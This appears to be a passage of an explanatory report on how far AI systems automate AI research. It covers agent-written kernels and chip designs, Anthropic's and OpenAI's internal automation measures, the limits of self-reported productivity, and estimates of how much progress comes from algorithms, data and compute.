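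Kernel benchmarks can also overstate the speed-ups that users will get. The best way to divide a calculation depends on the shapes of the matrices, and *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) cites evidence that speed-ups measured on only a few shapes shrink in production. Its agent therefore had to write attention kernels that worked across a broad range of cases. On Nvidia's Hopper chips, the agent's kernel was faster than Nvidia's cuDNN library in 111 of the 145 cases that cuDNN supports. Several of the decisive gains came from outside the main kernel code. One came from removing an unnecessary copying step that took about 38 microseconds per call, a delay that a test timing only the calculation would have missed.

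### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an average speed-up of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

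If the original code took 100 minutes, Opus 4's version would take about 33, the skilled person's 25 and Mythos Preview's just under two. This is a large improvement between models in eleven months on a fixed task, and Anthropic considers that comparison more informative than the absolute speedup. The human result is only a reference point, because Anthropic reports how long a person needs to reach a fourfold speedup but not how much faster the same person could make the code in a week.

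The article gives neither the size of the small model nor the hardware it trains on. In a footnote, Anthropic says the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. A frontier laboratory's specialists have already removed most of the obvious waste from their training code. A frontier run also spends part of its time passing results between thousands of processors, which a test on a small model may barely involve. By the formula above, a 52-fold speed-up of half the work would make the whole run only 1.96 times as fast.

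Agents find much less to improve in code that is already well optimised. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that when METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun with compute budgets of up to $10,000, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved gains of only 1 to 1.5%.

### Chip design

Circuits suit automated search for much the same reason as kernels. Engineers describe a chip in code, usually at the register-transfer level (RTL), which specifies how data moves and changes from one clock cycle to the next. An agent can rewrite this code, and existing tools can check that the circuit still behaves the same and estimate its power use, speed and area. AlphaEvolve used this approach to remove unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google put the change into a TPU design. By May 2026, Google DeepMind was describing AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs.

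On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published results from its own chip and from work with the chipmaker AMD. OpenAI's engineers began using o3-mini in early 2025 to help design Jalapeño, the company's first chip. The team estimates that changes its models proposed reduced the area of the standard cells, the circuit's basic building blocks, by about 13% in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI says the finished silicon confirmed these improvements. The saving for the whole chip depends on how much of it the vector and matrix units occupy.

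OpenAI reports gains of up to 14% in the power, performance and area of circuit designs for AMD's flagship GPU, compared with heavily optimised versions. It describes this as roughly a year of progress in less than five months, or at least 2.4 times the usual pace. AMD also verified single-digit percentage gains in important blocks of its next flagship CPU.

OpenAI did not divide the 14% into power, performance and area, so outsiders cannot tell whether the GPU would calculate faster, use less electricity or cost less to make. OpenAI said "up to" 14%, so that is the best result, and it gave no average. It did not name the GPU or the model that did the work, explain how it worked out a normal year of progress, or say how many engineers and how much computing the project took. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the result, since it is training a chip-design model with Synopsys, a maker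 of design software.

The same post describes a more controlled test, in which five models tried to increase the number of instructions per second that two small open-source processors could execute. A design scored zero if it failed a correctness check or took up more than 16 times the original area, a limit far looser than any commercial chipmaker could accept. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both processors when each model had about 112,000 tokens per run. All five models did better when they designed a processor from written requirements than when they improved an existing one. OpenAI concedes that this may be partly because the models could leave out features that did not help the score.

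### The delay before a better chip reaches a cluster

A laboratory can install a faster kernel on the chips it already has, but a better circuit has to go into a complete chip design. Engineers lay out that design physically and send it to a factory, a step called tape-out. They then test the first samples, fix faults, write kernels for the new chip, and build and connect the servers.

Developing a chip takes a long time even when a company moves quickly. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that the Jalapeño team went from the first RTL code to tape-out in nine months, compared with a usual 18 months to two years. He credited a talented team as well as AI. Engineers used Codex to optimise kernels in May 2026, when the first chips were coming online. A revised version reportedly delivers up to 25% more performance per watt than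 the first, so early samples may fall well short of what a design can achieve.

In June 2026, engineering samples of the chip were still running test workloads. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* reports that OpenAI expected small deployments around the end of 2026, nearly two years after o3-mini's first contributions, and a broader rollout in 2027. The larger programme with Broadcom, which helps develop the chips, runs until the end of 2029, according to OpenAI (2025).

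Even then, Jalapeño will not directly speed up pre-training, because it is an inference chip, which runs finished models. It could free other chips for training if OpenAI used it to serve users. AMD has included some of the AI-written changes in a GPU design it recently sent for manufacturing and is saving others for future versions, so these changes also won't speed up training until those GPUs are in use.

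### More experiments from the same hardware

Faster training software shortens experiments as well as the final training run, so it helps research before the final run begins. If a laboratory can train its test models twice as fast, it can train up to twice as many in the same time on the same processors. The gain is smaller if other steps take a fixed time. For example, if an experiment needs five minutes of training and one minute to start up and score the model, doubling the training speed cuts the total from 6 minutes to 3.5, so one processor can run about 17 experiments an hour instead of 10. Kernels tuned for the final model may also speed up small test models less, because their matrices have different shapes.

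Searching for faster code also uses computing, but the laboratory runs the search once and can use the result in every later run. Whether the extra experiments that faster code allows lead to better models depends on what the laboratory chooses to test.

Faster kernels can also change which ideas are worth adopting. A new network design often runs slowly at first because nobody has written good kernels for it. The mixture-of-experts layout that Microsoft AI rejected was slightly better in FLOPs but worse in running time. If an agent could write kernels that let it use the hardware as efficiently as the old layout, it would become a small improvement.

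## What laboratories report about AI's share of their research

In May 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who had published autoresearch two months earlier, joined Anthropic's pre-training team. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the team, wrote in a post quoted by Quartz that Karpathy would build a group focused on using Claude to accelerate pre-training research. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* describes the group's purpose in the same way. Anthropic has since published several figures on how much of its research Claude does, but they cover the whole company or all of its AI research, with no separate figure for Karpathy's group.

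### The share of code that AI writes

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

The 80% figure counts lines of merged code. Anthropic considers it conservative because its tracking system misses some of Claude's lines, and the remainder includes code that other programs generate automatically. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. This difference matters for pre-training because the 80% figure leaves out much of the code that people and agents write for experiments. For example, a researcher who tests a new optimizer on a small model may never merge the code if the idea fails.

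AI can write a large share of the code while doing a smaller share of the work. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines a day, as before, and Claude adds 400 lines for charts and logs. Claude's share is 80%, but it has taken over none of the engineer's old work. Anthropic's figures alone do not rule this out. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times the old daily amount. Much of that 20% is probably automatically generated code or Claude's code that the system didn't attribute to it, since one employee reported not having written any code for about five months.

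Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The extra code has also shifted work to human reviewers, who can't keep up, so Claude checks every proposed change before it is merged. When Anthropic ran this check on old changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. Google's engineers also build search, advertising and phone software, so this is even weaker evidence about AI research than Anthropic's figure. The two percentages don't show that Anthropic has automated more of its research than Google has. Meta's *KernelEvolve* covers one kind of job, writing kernels, and gives no share for the company's research as a whole.

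### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a measure that covers research decisions and experiments as well as code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* calls it a way to track how much of AI research and development AI itself performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. The scale runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels:

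- At AL3, AI "collaborates": it does large parts of a task while a person directs it closely.
- At AL4, AI "leads": it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work. Anthropic found no area in which Claude had reached AL5.

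"Leads" is a misleading name for AL4, because a person still chooses and supervises the task. For example, a researcher might decide that a new weight-decay schedule is worth studying and ask Claude to test it on models of three sizes. Claude could then plan the runs, write the code and report the results. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the 26% as work "driven" by Claude, which makes such delegated work sound more independent than it is.

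The sharp rise since February may also exaggerate the change in what Claude does. The index sorts work into levels, so a small improvement can move many tasks across a boundary. If Claude could do 70% of a certain kind of task in February and 80% in August, and raters drew the line for "most of a task" at 75%, all tasks of that kind would move from AL3 to AL4. The 26% would be accurate for August, but the increase would be a poor measure of how much time people had saved.

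Anthropic's models made the ratings, using Slack messages and other internal records. Agents log nearly everything they do, but a researcher who thinks about a problem on the way home leaves no record of it. Ratings based on records could therefore underestimate the human contribution, even if the rater is impartial. A model may also rate a similar model's work too generously. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method for comparing results across companies. It plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data to monitor such figures.

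Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. This figure measures activity, so an agent repeating a failed experiment counts as much as one that finds a better training method.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set targets of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the intern target by its own measurements.

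OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a required success rate, so an agent could meet it whether it completes one in three such tasks or nine in ten. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

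By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so 3.1 of them are about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for each researcher at work. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. An agent might finish a week's work in an hour, or spend an hour on code that nobody uses, so the ratio doesn't measure how long people would have needed to do the same work.

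Usage also varies widely between researchers. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day, while the top tenth each used more than $7,000. An average for the whole organisation is therefore a poor guide to how a typical researcher works.

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI also reached a record in August, in data going back to January 2025. OpenAI notes that its available compute grew significantly over the same period, so the agents may not account for all of the increase. The channels where researchers ask colleagues for technical help provide better evidence that the agents save time. Traffic in one of the main channels has fallen, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions have moved. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong.

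OpenAI sorted the agents' output, measured in tokens, into types of research work. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction. Token counts are a poor way to compare code with decisions, because an agent can write thousands of tokens of code to run an experiment, while a decision to cancel it can take only a few words.

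OpenAI also used an AI classifier to check whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed and excluded those with unclear outcomes. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded at 70% of these tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 35% without help. The definition of an intern also includes longer tasks, and OpenAI found that agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex.

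According to OpenAI, success rates generally increased across several of the groups between January and July. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam instead interprets OpenAI's results as showing that reliability on real research tasks stayed flat. Even if Naam is right, the agents may have improved, because researchers were giving them more ambitious work over time. Tasks are grouped by how long they would take a person, so a routine six-hour task is in the same group as a six-hour task that requires careful judgement. But flat reliability would still limit a laboratory's gains, since its researchers would have to check and correct the agents as often as before.

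Anthropic has tested one part of this judgement, choosing what to do next. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. For each one, it showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session ended, compared Claude's answer with what the researcher had done. It rated the answer from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, as better in 51% of cases. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

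These moments favoured the models, because Anthropic had picked ones where the researcher made a mistake. In a second set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Researchers can't know in advance which kind of moment they are in. If the two kinds were equally common, always following Mythos Preview would beat the researcher's own choice about 42% of the time. The improvement between models is evidence of better judgement on this test, but it doesn't show that Claude's judgement is better than a researcher's overall.

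### Why self-reports mislead

Companies often ask their staff how much AI helps them, but people are bad at estimating this. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers could use AI on some tasks but not on others. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had actually made them about 20% slower.

That trial used models from the generation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it is no longer good evidence about whether AI slows developers down. It still gives reason to doubt self-reports, such as a METR survey in which engineers and researchers estimated on average that AI made them about twice as productive. METR later could not repeat the trial because too many developers wanted to use AI on all their work. Their refusal to work without AI suggests that the tools had become much more useful, but it also left METR without the comparison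 group that had shown developers' earlier estimates to be wrong.

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question or their own biases.

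In a May 2026 review, METR criticised an earlier survey that Anthropic had used to support a claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. In that survey, an error that made Claude look less useful would have supported Anthropic's argument, whereas in the March poll the main concern is that staff overestimated their gains.

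### Estimating productivity from code

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's eightfold increase in the amount of code to estimate researcher uplift, which is how many times more productive a researcher is with AI than without it. The estimate depends on assumptions about how researchers divide their time. Kwa presents the result as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree.

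His simplest model divides research into coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and planning experiments. If coding took up a share β of a researcher's time before AI, the amount of code rises by a factor M, and the amount of other work stays the same, the uplift U is:

U = M^β

If researchers spent half their time coding, β is 0.5. With M = 8, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.83. Productivity rises much less than code output because researchers still have to do the other half of the work.

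This formula assumes that coding can replace other work to a moderate degree. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The formula above applies when σ is 1. When σ is lower, extra code is of little use without more thinking to go with it. When σ is higher, a researcher can make up for less thinking by writing more code, for example by testing ten ideas instead of working out which one is best. Kwa recalculated the uplift for different values, assuming that researchers divide their time in the most productive way:

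| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1.0 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2.0 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3.0 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with σ because the amount of code is already known. If σ is 0.5, researchers move most of their time to other work, so AI must have made each hour of coding 23 times as productive for total output to rise eightfold. If σ is 3, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies record how researchers spend their time. These records would show which row of the table is closest to the truth.

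The choice of β matters far more. Kwa used 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. The simple formula would give an uplift of 1.87 if researchers had spent 30% of their time coding, and 4.29 if they had spent 70%. Kwa acknowledges that a more thorough analysis should vary β.

Each line of code may also be worth less than before. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, and Kwa's estimate of the uplift fell to between 2.33 and 2.66 when he accounted for this. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In the 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per finished task. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase in output is about 4.4 times and the uplift is 1.84 to 2.08.

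People also use AI for work they would not otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error in Anthropic's systems. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned someone to this for four years, so the fixes were useful but did not save it that much labour. Kwa describes less useful work from METR, such as an interactive diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other. Researchers may also write more code because they enjoy working with agents.

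However, the simple model assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. This is more informative than a raw count of lines because he states each assumption and other people can change it. An uplift below 2 is still plausible if AI code is very wordy or coding was a small part of the job. Kwa is also estimating how much a researcher produces, not how fast the models improve, which depends on compute as well.

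### Measures of pre-training itself

Very few of these figures are specific to pre-training. Anthropic's share of merged code covers its whole codebase, including its products. The company's automation index covers all AI research and development, including safety. In one week of July 2026, safety work took up about 12% of the compute Anthropic used for AI-driven research. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

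In one case, a routine software upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days. A faster fix gets experiments running again sooner but does not improve the training method.

The loss figures in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* measure pre-training directly. On the company's main test data, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. But more compute, better data and human ideas also reduce the loss, so the figures do not isolate AI's contribution.

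A laboratory could estimate how much AI agents' ideas contribute to its efficiency gains by recording who proposed each change to its training recipe and how much compute the change saved. Suppose a year's changes together cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.5, and the changes that agents proposed cut it by a factor of 1.1. Because these factors multiply, the laboratory would compare their logarithms. The ratio ln(1.1)/ln(1.5) is about 0.24, so the agents' ideas would account for roughly a quarter of the gain. The laboratory would need a separate estimate for agents' work on the code and experiments behind people's ideas.

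A detailed record of this kind would also help competitors by showing them which changes worked. The same concern limits what outside evaluators can publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive internal evidence but redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

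## How much progress comes from algorithms rather than compute

Outsiders rarely know which changes a laboratory has made to its training recipe, but they can estimate the combined effect from published models. If one model reaches a certain score with 9 × 10²³ FLOPs and a model released a year later reaches it with 3 × 10²³, the compute multiplier for that year is 3. Researchers call this improvement algorithmic progress, although it also includes better data. Automated research would be worth much less if most progress came from buying more chips, so its value depends heavily on the claim that better methods matter as much as more hardware.

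### Amodei's compute multipliers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made an early version of this claim in a January 2025 essay, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that seemed to rival American ones at a much lower cost. He described a curve that relates the cost of training to a model's ability. Developers can move along the curve by spending more, or shift it by finding a better method. In his example, a method with a compute multiplier of 2 halves the cost of a given score on a coding task, so 40% costs $5 million instead of $10 million, and 60% costs $50 million instead of $100 million. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes his guess that better methods were worth about a fourfold increase in compute each year.

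Amodei thought DeepSeek's model fitted this trend. In a passage in OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*, he said it came close to American models 7 to 10 months older, "for a good deal less cost". If costs fall fourfold a year, a developer 7 to 10 months behind should need 31 to 45% of the original budget.

Amodei's curve doesn't isolate the effect of algorithms, because newer chips also shift it, as does software that uses the hardware more efficiently. His example also assumes that a better method saves the same fraction of the cost at every scale. Later research suggests this is wrong for the most important methods.

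### Fitting a yearly multiplier

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. They replaced the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, with "effective" amounts that grow over time:

N_eff = N·e^(g(Y−Y₀)) and D_eff = D·e^(h(Y−Y₀))

Y is the date of the model, Y₀ is a reference year, and g and h are yearly growth rates due to better methods. A later model therefore performs as if it had more parameters and data than it has. Since compute is proportional to N times D, better methods make effective compute grow at the rate g + h.

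"Algorithmic progress in language models" draws on about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 with published or newly measured losses on long-established text datasets. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. Algorithms therefore became 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, times more efficient each year, which people usually round to 3. The interval corresponds to 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. Even so, the paper concludes that growth in compute contributed more to performance than algorithms did.

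This approach assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit can easily attribute the effect of compute to methods, or the reverse. Parker Whitfill raised this objection, and in Epoch AI's review of this and other estimates, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho accepts that it is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Correcting for it might reduce the estimated growth rate as much as ninefold. A recalculation with updated data also widened the confidence interval to 1.5–64× per year.

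Loss on old text collections says little about coding or mathematics, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models into a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability, C, depends on its training compute, F, as follows:

C = k·ln F + b

The constant k measures how much capability extra compute buys, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate takes three steps:

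1. They find k from families of models that share the same training recipe and differ in compute. Within a family b stays constant, so the slope of the line gives k.
2. They use this k to work out b for all the other models.
3. They measure how much b rises each year among the most capable models, and convert the rise, Δb, into a compute multiplier of e^(Δb/k).

The average k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives growth of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times, a year. The estimate excludes models known to be distilled, meaning trained on the output of a larger model.

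The weak point is k, which is estimated from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Llama 2 alone gives a multiplier of 4 a year, the first Llama gives 5, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. The Llama 3.1 models gained less capability from extra compute, so the method attributes more of the industry's progress to algorithms. With statistical error included, the multiplier ranges from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

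The estimate also depends on the target score chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easy target makes algorithms look unimportant, because early methods can reach it with a bit more compute. With a hard enough target, algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress, because early methods might never reach it with any amount of compute.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that several estimates near 3 or 4 measure different things, so their similarity is not independent confirmation. The 2024 estimate covers the compute needed to reach a given loss. Amodei was describing the cost of training. A third figure, about 3, is for the price of using a finished model, after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

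### Dividing the credit

To compare algorithms with compute, one also needs the growth rate of training compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an analysis from Epoch AI that puts it at 4 to 5 times a year for frontier models, and they use 4.1 for notable models generally. If compute grows 5 times a year and algorithms make each unit 3 times as effective, effective compute grows 15 times. As with the shares of individual changes to a recipe, the comparison uses logarithms:

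algorithms' share = ln(a) / (ln(a) + ln(c))

Here a is the yearly multiplier from algorithms and c is the yearly growth in compute.

| Multiplier from algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0% |
| 3 | 15 | 41% |
| 4 | 20 | 46% |
| 6 | 30 | 53% |
| 10 | 50 | 59% |
| 50 | 250 | 71% |

The central estimates of algorithms' share of progress are 41% (2024) and 53% (2025), so it is reasonable to say that algorithms have mattered about as much as compute. If compute grew 4.1-fold a year instead of 5-fold, the shares would be 44% and 56%. The 2025 estimate is very uncertain, however, with a range from no contribution to more than two-thirds.

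The share of progress from algorithms can also rise without any improvement in research. If a chip shortage limited compute growth to twofold a year, an algorithmic multiplier of 3 would account for 61% of progress instead of 41%. Total progress would be slower, because effective compute would grow only sixfold a year.

### Catching up with an old level

The highest estimates of algorithmic progress instead measure the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a level of capability that someone has already reached. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) that this compute fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year for models from 2023 to 2025.

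Scher chose a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score, he listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The median rate of decline in compute across the scores was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the scores he trusted more was 57-fold a year.

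Two models from the Chinese developer Qwen show how fast algorithmic progress can be. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute. A tenfold saving in that time equals about 40-fold a year. The comparison favours the newer model, which reasons at length before it answers and so uses more compute on each question. But the two base models were also close in ability, so reasoning does not account for the whole gain.

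Unlike the leader, followers know that a capability is possible, may know how it was achieved, and can train on the output of a more capable model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of BERT, an older language model, with 3% of the training compute. The implied multiplier of more than 30 leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Training on BERT's output also doesn't help anyone build a better model than BERT with the same compute. A laboratory at the frontier has no more capable model to copy, so it can't use this kind of saving to get further ahead.

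The first model to reach a score may have used far more compute than it needed. In Scher's data, Grok 3 was the first to reach 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about a week later with much less compute. Training did not become many times more efficient in that week, but the line for the compute needed to reach this score falls by a factor of about 30,000 a year, while the line for another score falls by a factor of only 2. A commenter on the full version of the post argued that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model were driving the results. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44, but the median stayed at 16. After considering other evidence, his best guess was 20 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 200.

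| Estimate | What it compares | Multiplier per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on text, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.8–5.3, or 1.5–64 with updated data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability of leading models | 6 | 1–50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models with the best methods at each date | 9 | 3–40 |
| MIRI | Cheapest model to reach an existing level | 16–60 | 2–200 around a best guess of 20 |
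| Epoch AI | Ho's overall judgement, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 |

None of these estimates properly accounts for post-training, because developers publish little about how much compute it takes. The figures of 3 and 6 are more useful than MIRI's for estimating the pace at the frontier. The higher figure is better evidence of how long a lead in capability can last.

### Gains that grow with scale

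The 2024 estimate implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but a statistical fit can't show which inventions produced this gain. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source by testing well-known improvements directly.

Their ablations, which tested one change at a time, covered activation functions, positional encodings, normalization, learning-rate schedules and optimizers. Most of these changes had a multiplier below 2, and together with the change of architecture they gave the 7.9 reported earlier. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts layers, better data and better tokenizers brought the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

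Next they tested whether the gains grow with compute. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. After they subtracted the loss that no model can remove, the transformer's loss was proportional to C^(−0.093) and the LSTM's to C^(−0.067), where C is training compute. To match a transformer, an LSTM needs compute that grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each time the transformer's compute grows tenfold, its compute advantage over the LSTM grows by a factor of 10^0.39, or about 2.4. A transformer without four of the main improvements since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093, so those improvements help by roughly the same factor at every size.

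A change in how developers divide compute between parameters and data also matters more at scale. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger model, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Following the older advice wastes more compute as the budget grows.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the scale of notable models in 2023 (about 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs), the switch to the transformer multiplied training efficiency by 352, and a better balance between parameters and data multiplied it by 3.7. All the other changes they counted multiplied it by 2.6. The total gain is a factor of about 3,360, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. This is equivalent to a factor of 2.1 a year, somewhat below the 2024 estimate. Better data and many small inventions might explain the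 remaining gap, which is a factor of 6.5.

Amodei's example had the same multiplier at $10 million as at $100 million. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the largest algorithmic gain of the period grew with the compute budget. At a tiny budget of 10¹⁶ FLOPs, a decade of better algorithms might have yielded only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to Moore's law, the long-run improvement in chips. Developers with large budgets gained far more from the same published ideas.

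The yearly multiplier also depends on the older method chosen for comparison. Suppose a developer trains the same design, a transformer with mixture-of-experts layers, on a larger budget each year. Its efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by 63% a year simply because the runs are getting bigger, while its gain over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2. Measured algorithmic progress can therefore be rapid even when there are no new algorithms.

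These results are extrapolated from models that take a few hours to train to runs many thousands of times larger. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% up or down, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they have transformers. The finding that a few changes dominate held up across these checks, but the total is very uncertain.

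### How much is due to data

Ho has another reason to doubt that new algorithms explain the whole trend. Progress of 10 times a year over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would make the later model about a million times more efficient, yet their designs are not that different. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren argues that much of the progress compute does not explain comes from better data, so "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for it.

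In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested this with public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and dataset, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs each, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one gave a multiplier of 12.0. Replacing the 2019 recipe (GPT-2's) with the 2025 one gave a multiplier of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the two gains combined.

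The gains overlap a good deal, although Patel and Han call them mostly independent. If they were independent, the gains of 12.0 and 3.7 times would multiply to about 44, but changing both gave only 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. Patel and Han call the gains independent because their effects on the benchmark score roughly add up, which is not the same as the savings in compute multiplying.

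Careful data selection probably helps small models most, because they have little capacity to waste on bad text. Large models need so much text that strict filtering would mean training on the same pages many times. Many recipe improvements were meant to stop large runs from failing or running out of memory, and an experiment on small models shows almost none of that benefit. The result is good evidence that data matters, but the ratio may be quite different at the frontier.

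It would be encouraging for automated research if data were the main source of progress. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher cited by Patel and Han, notes that agents could test many data improvements by training on different data and comparing the results. But most of the datasets in the study are selections from the same collection of web pages, and the gains from choosing more carefully are limited.

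### Ideas that needed more compute

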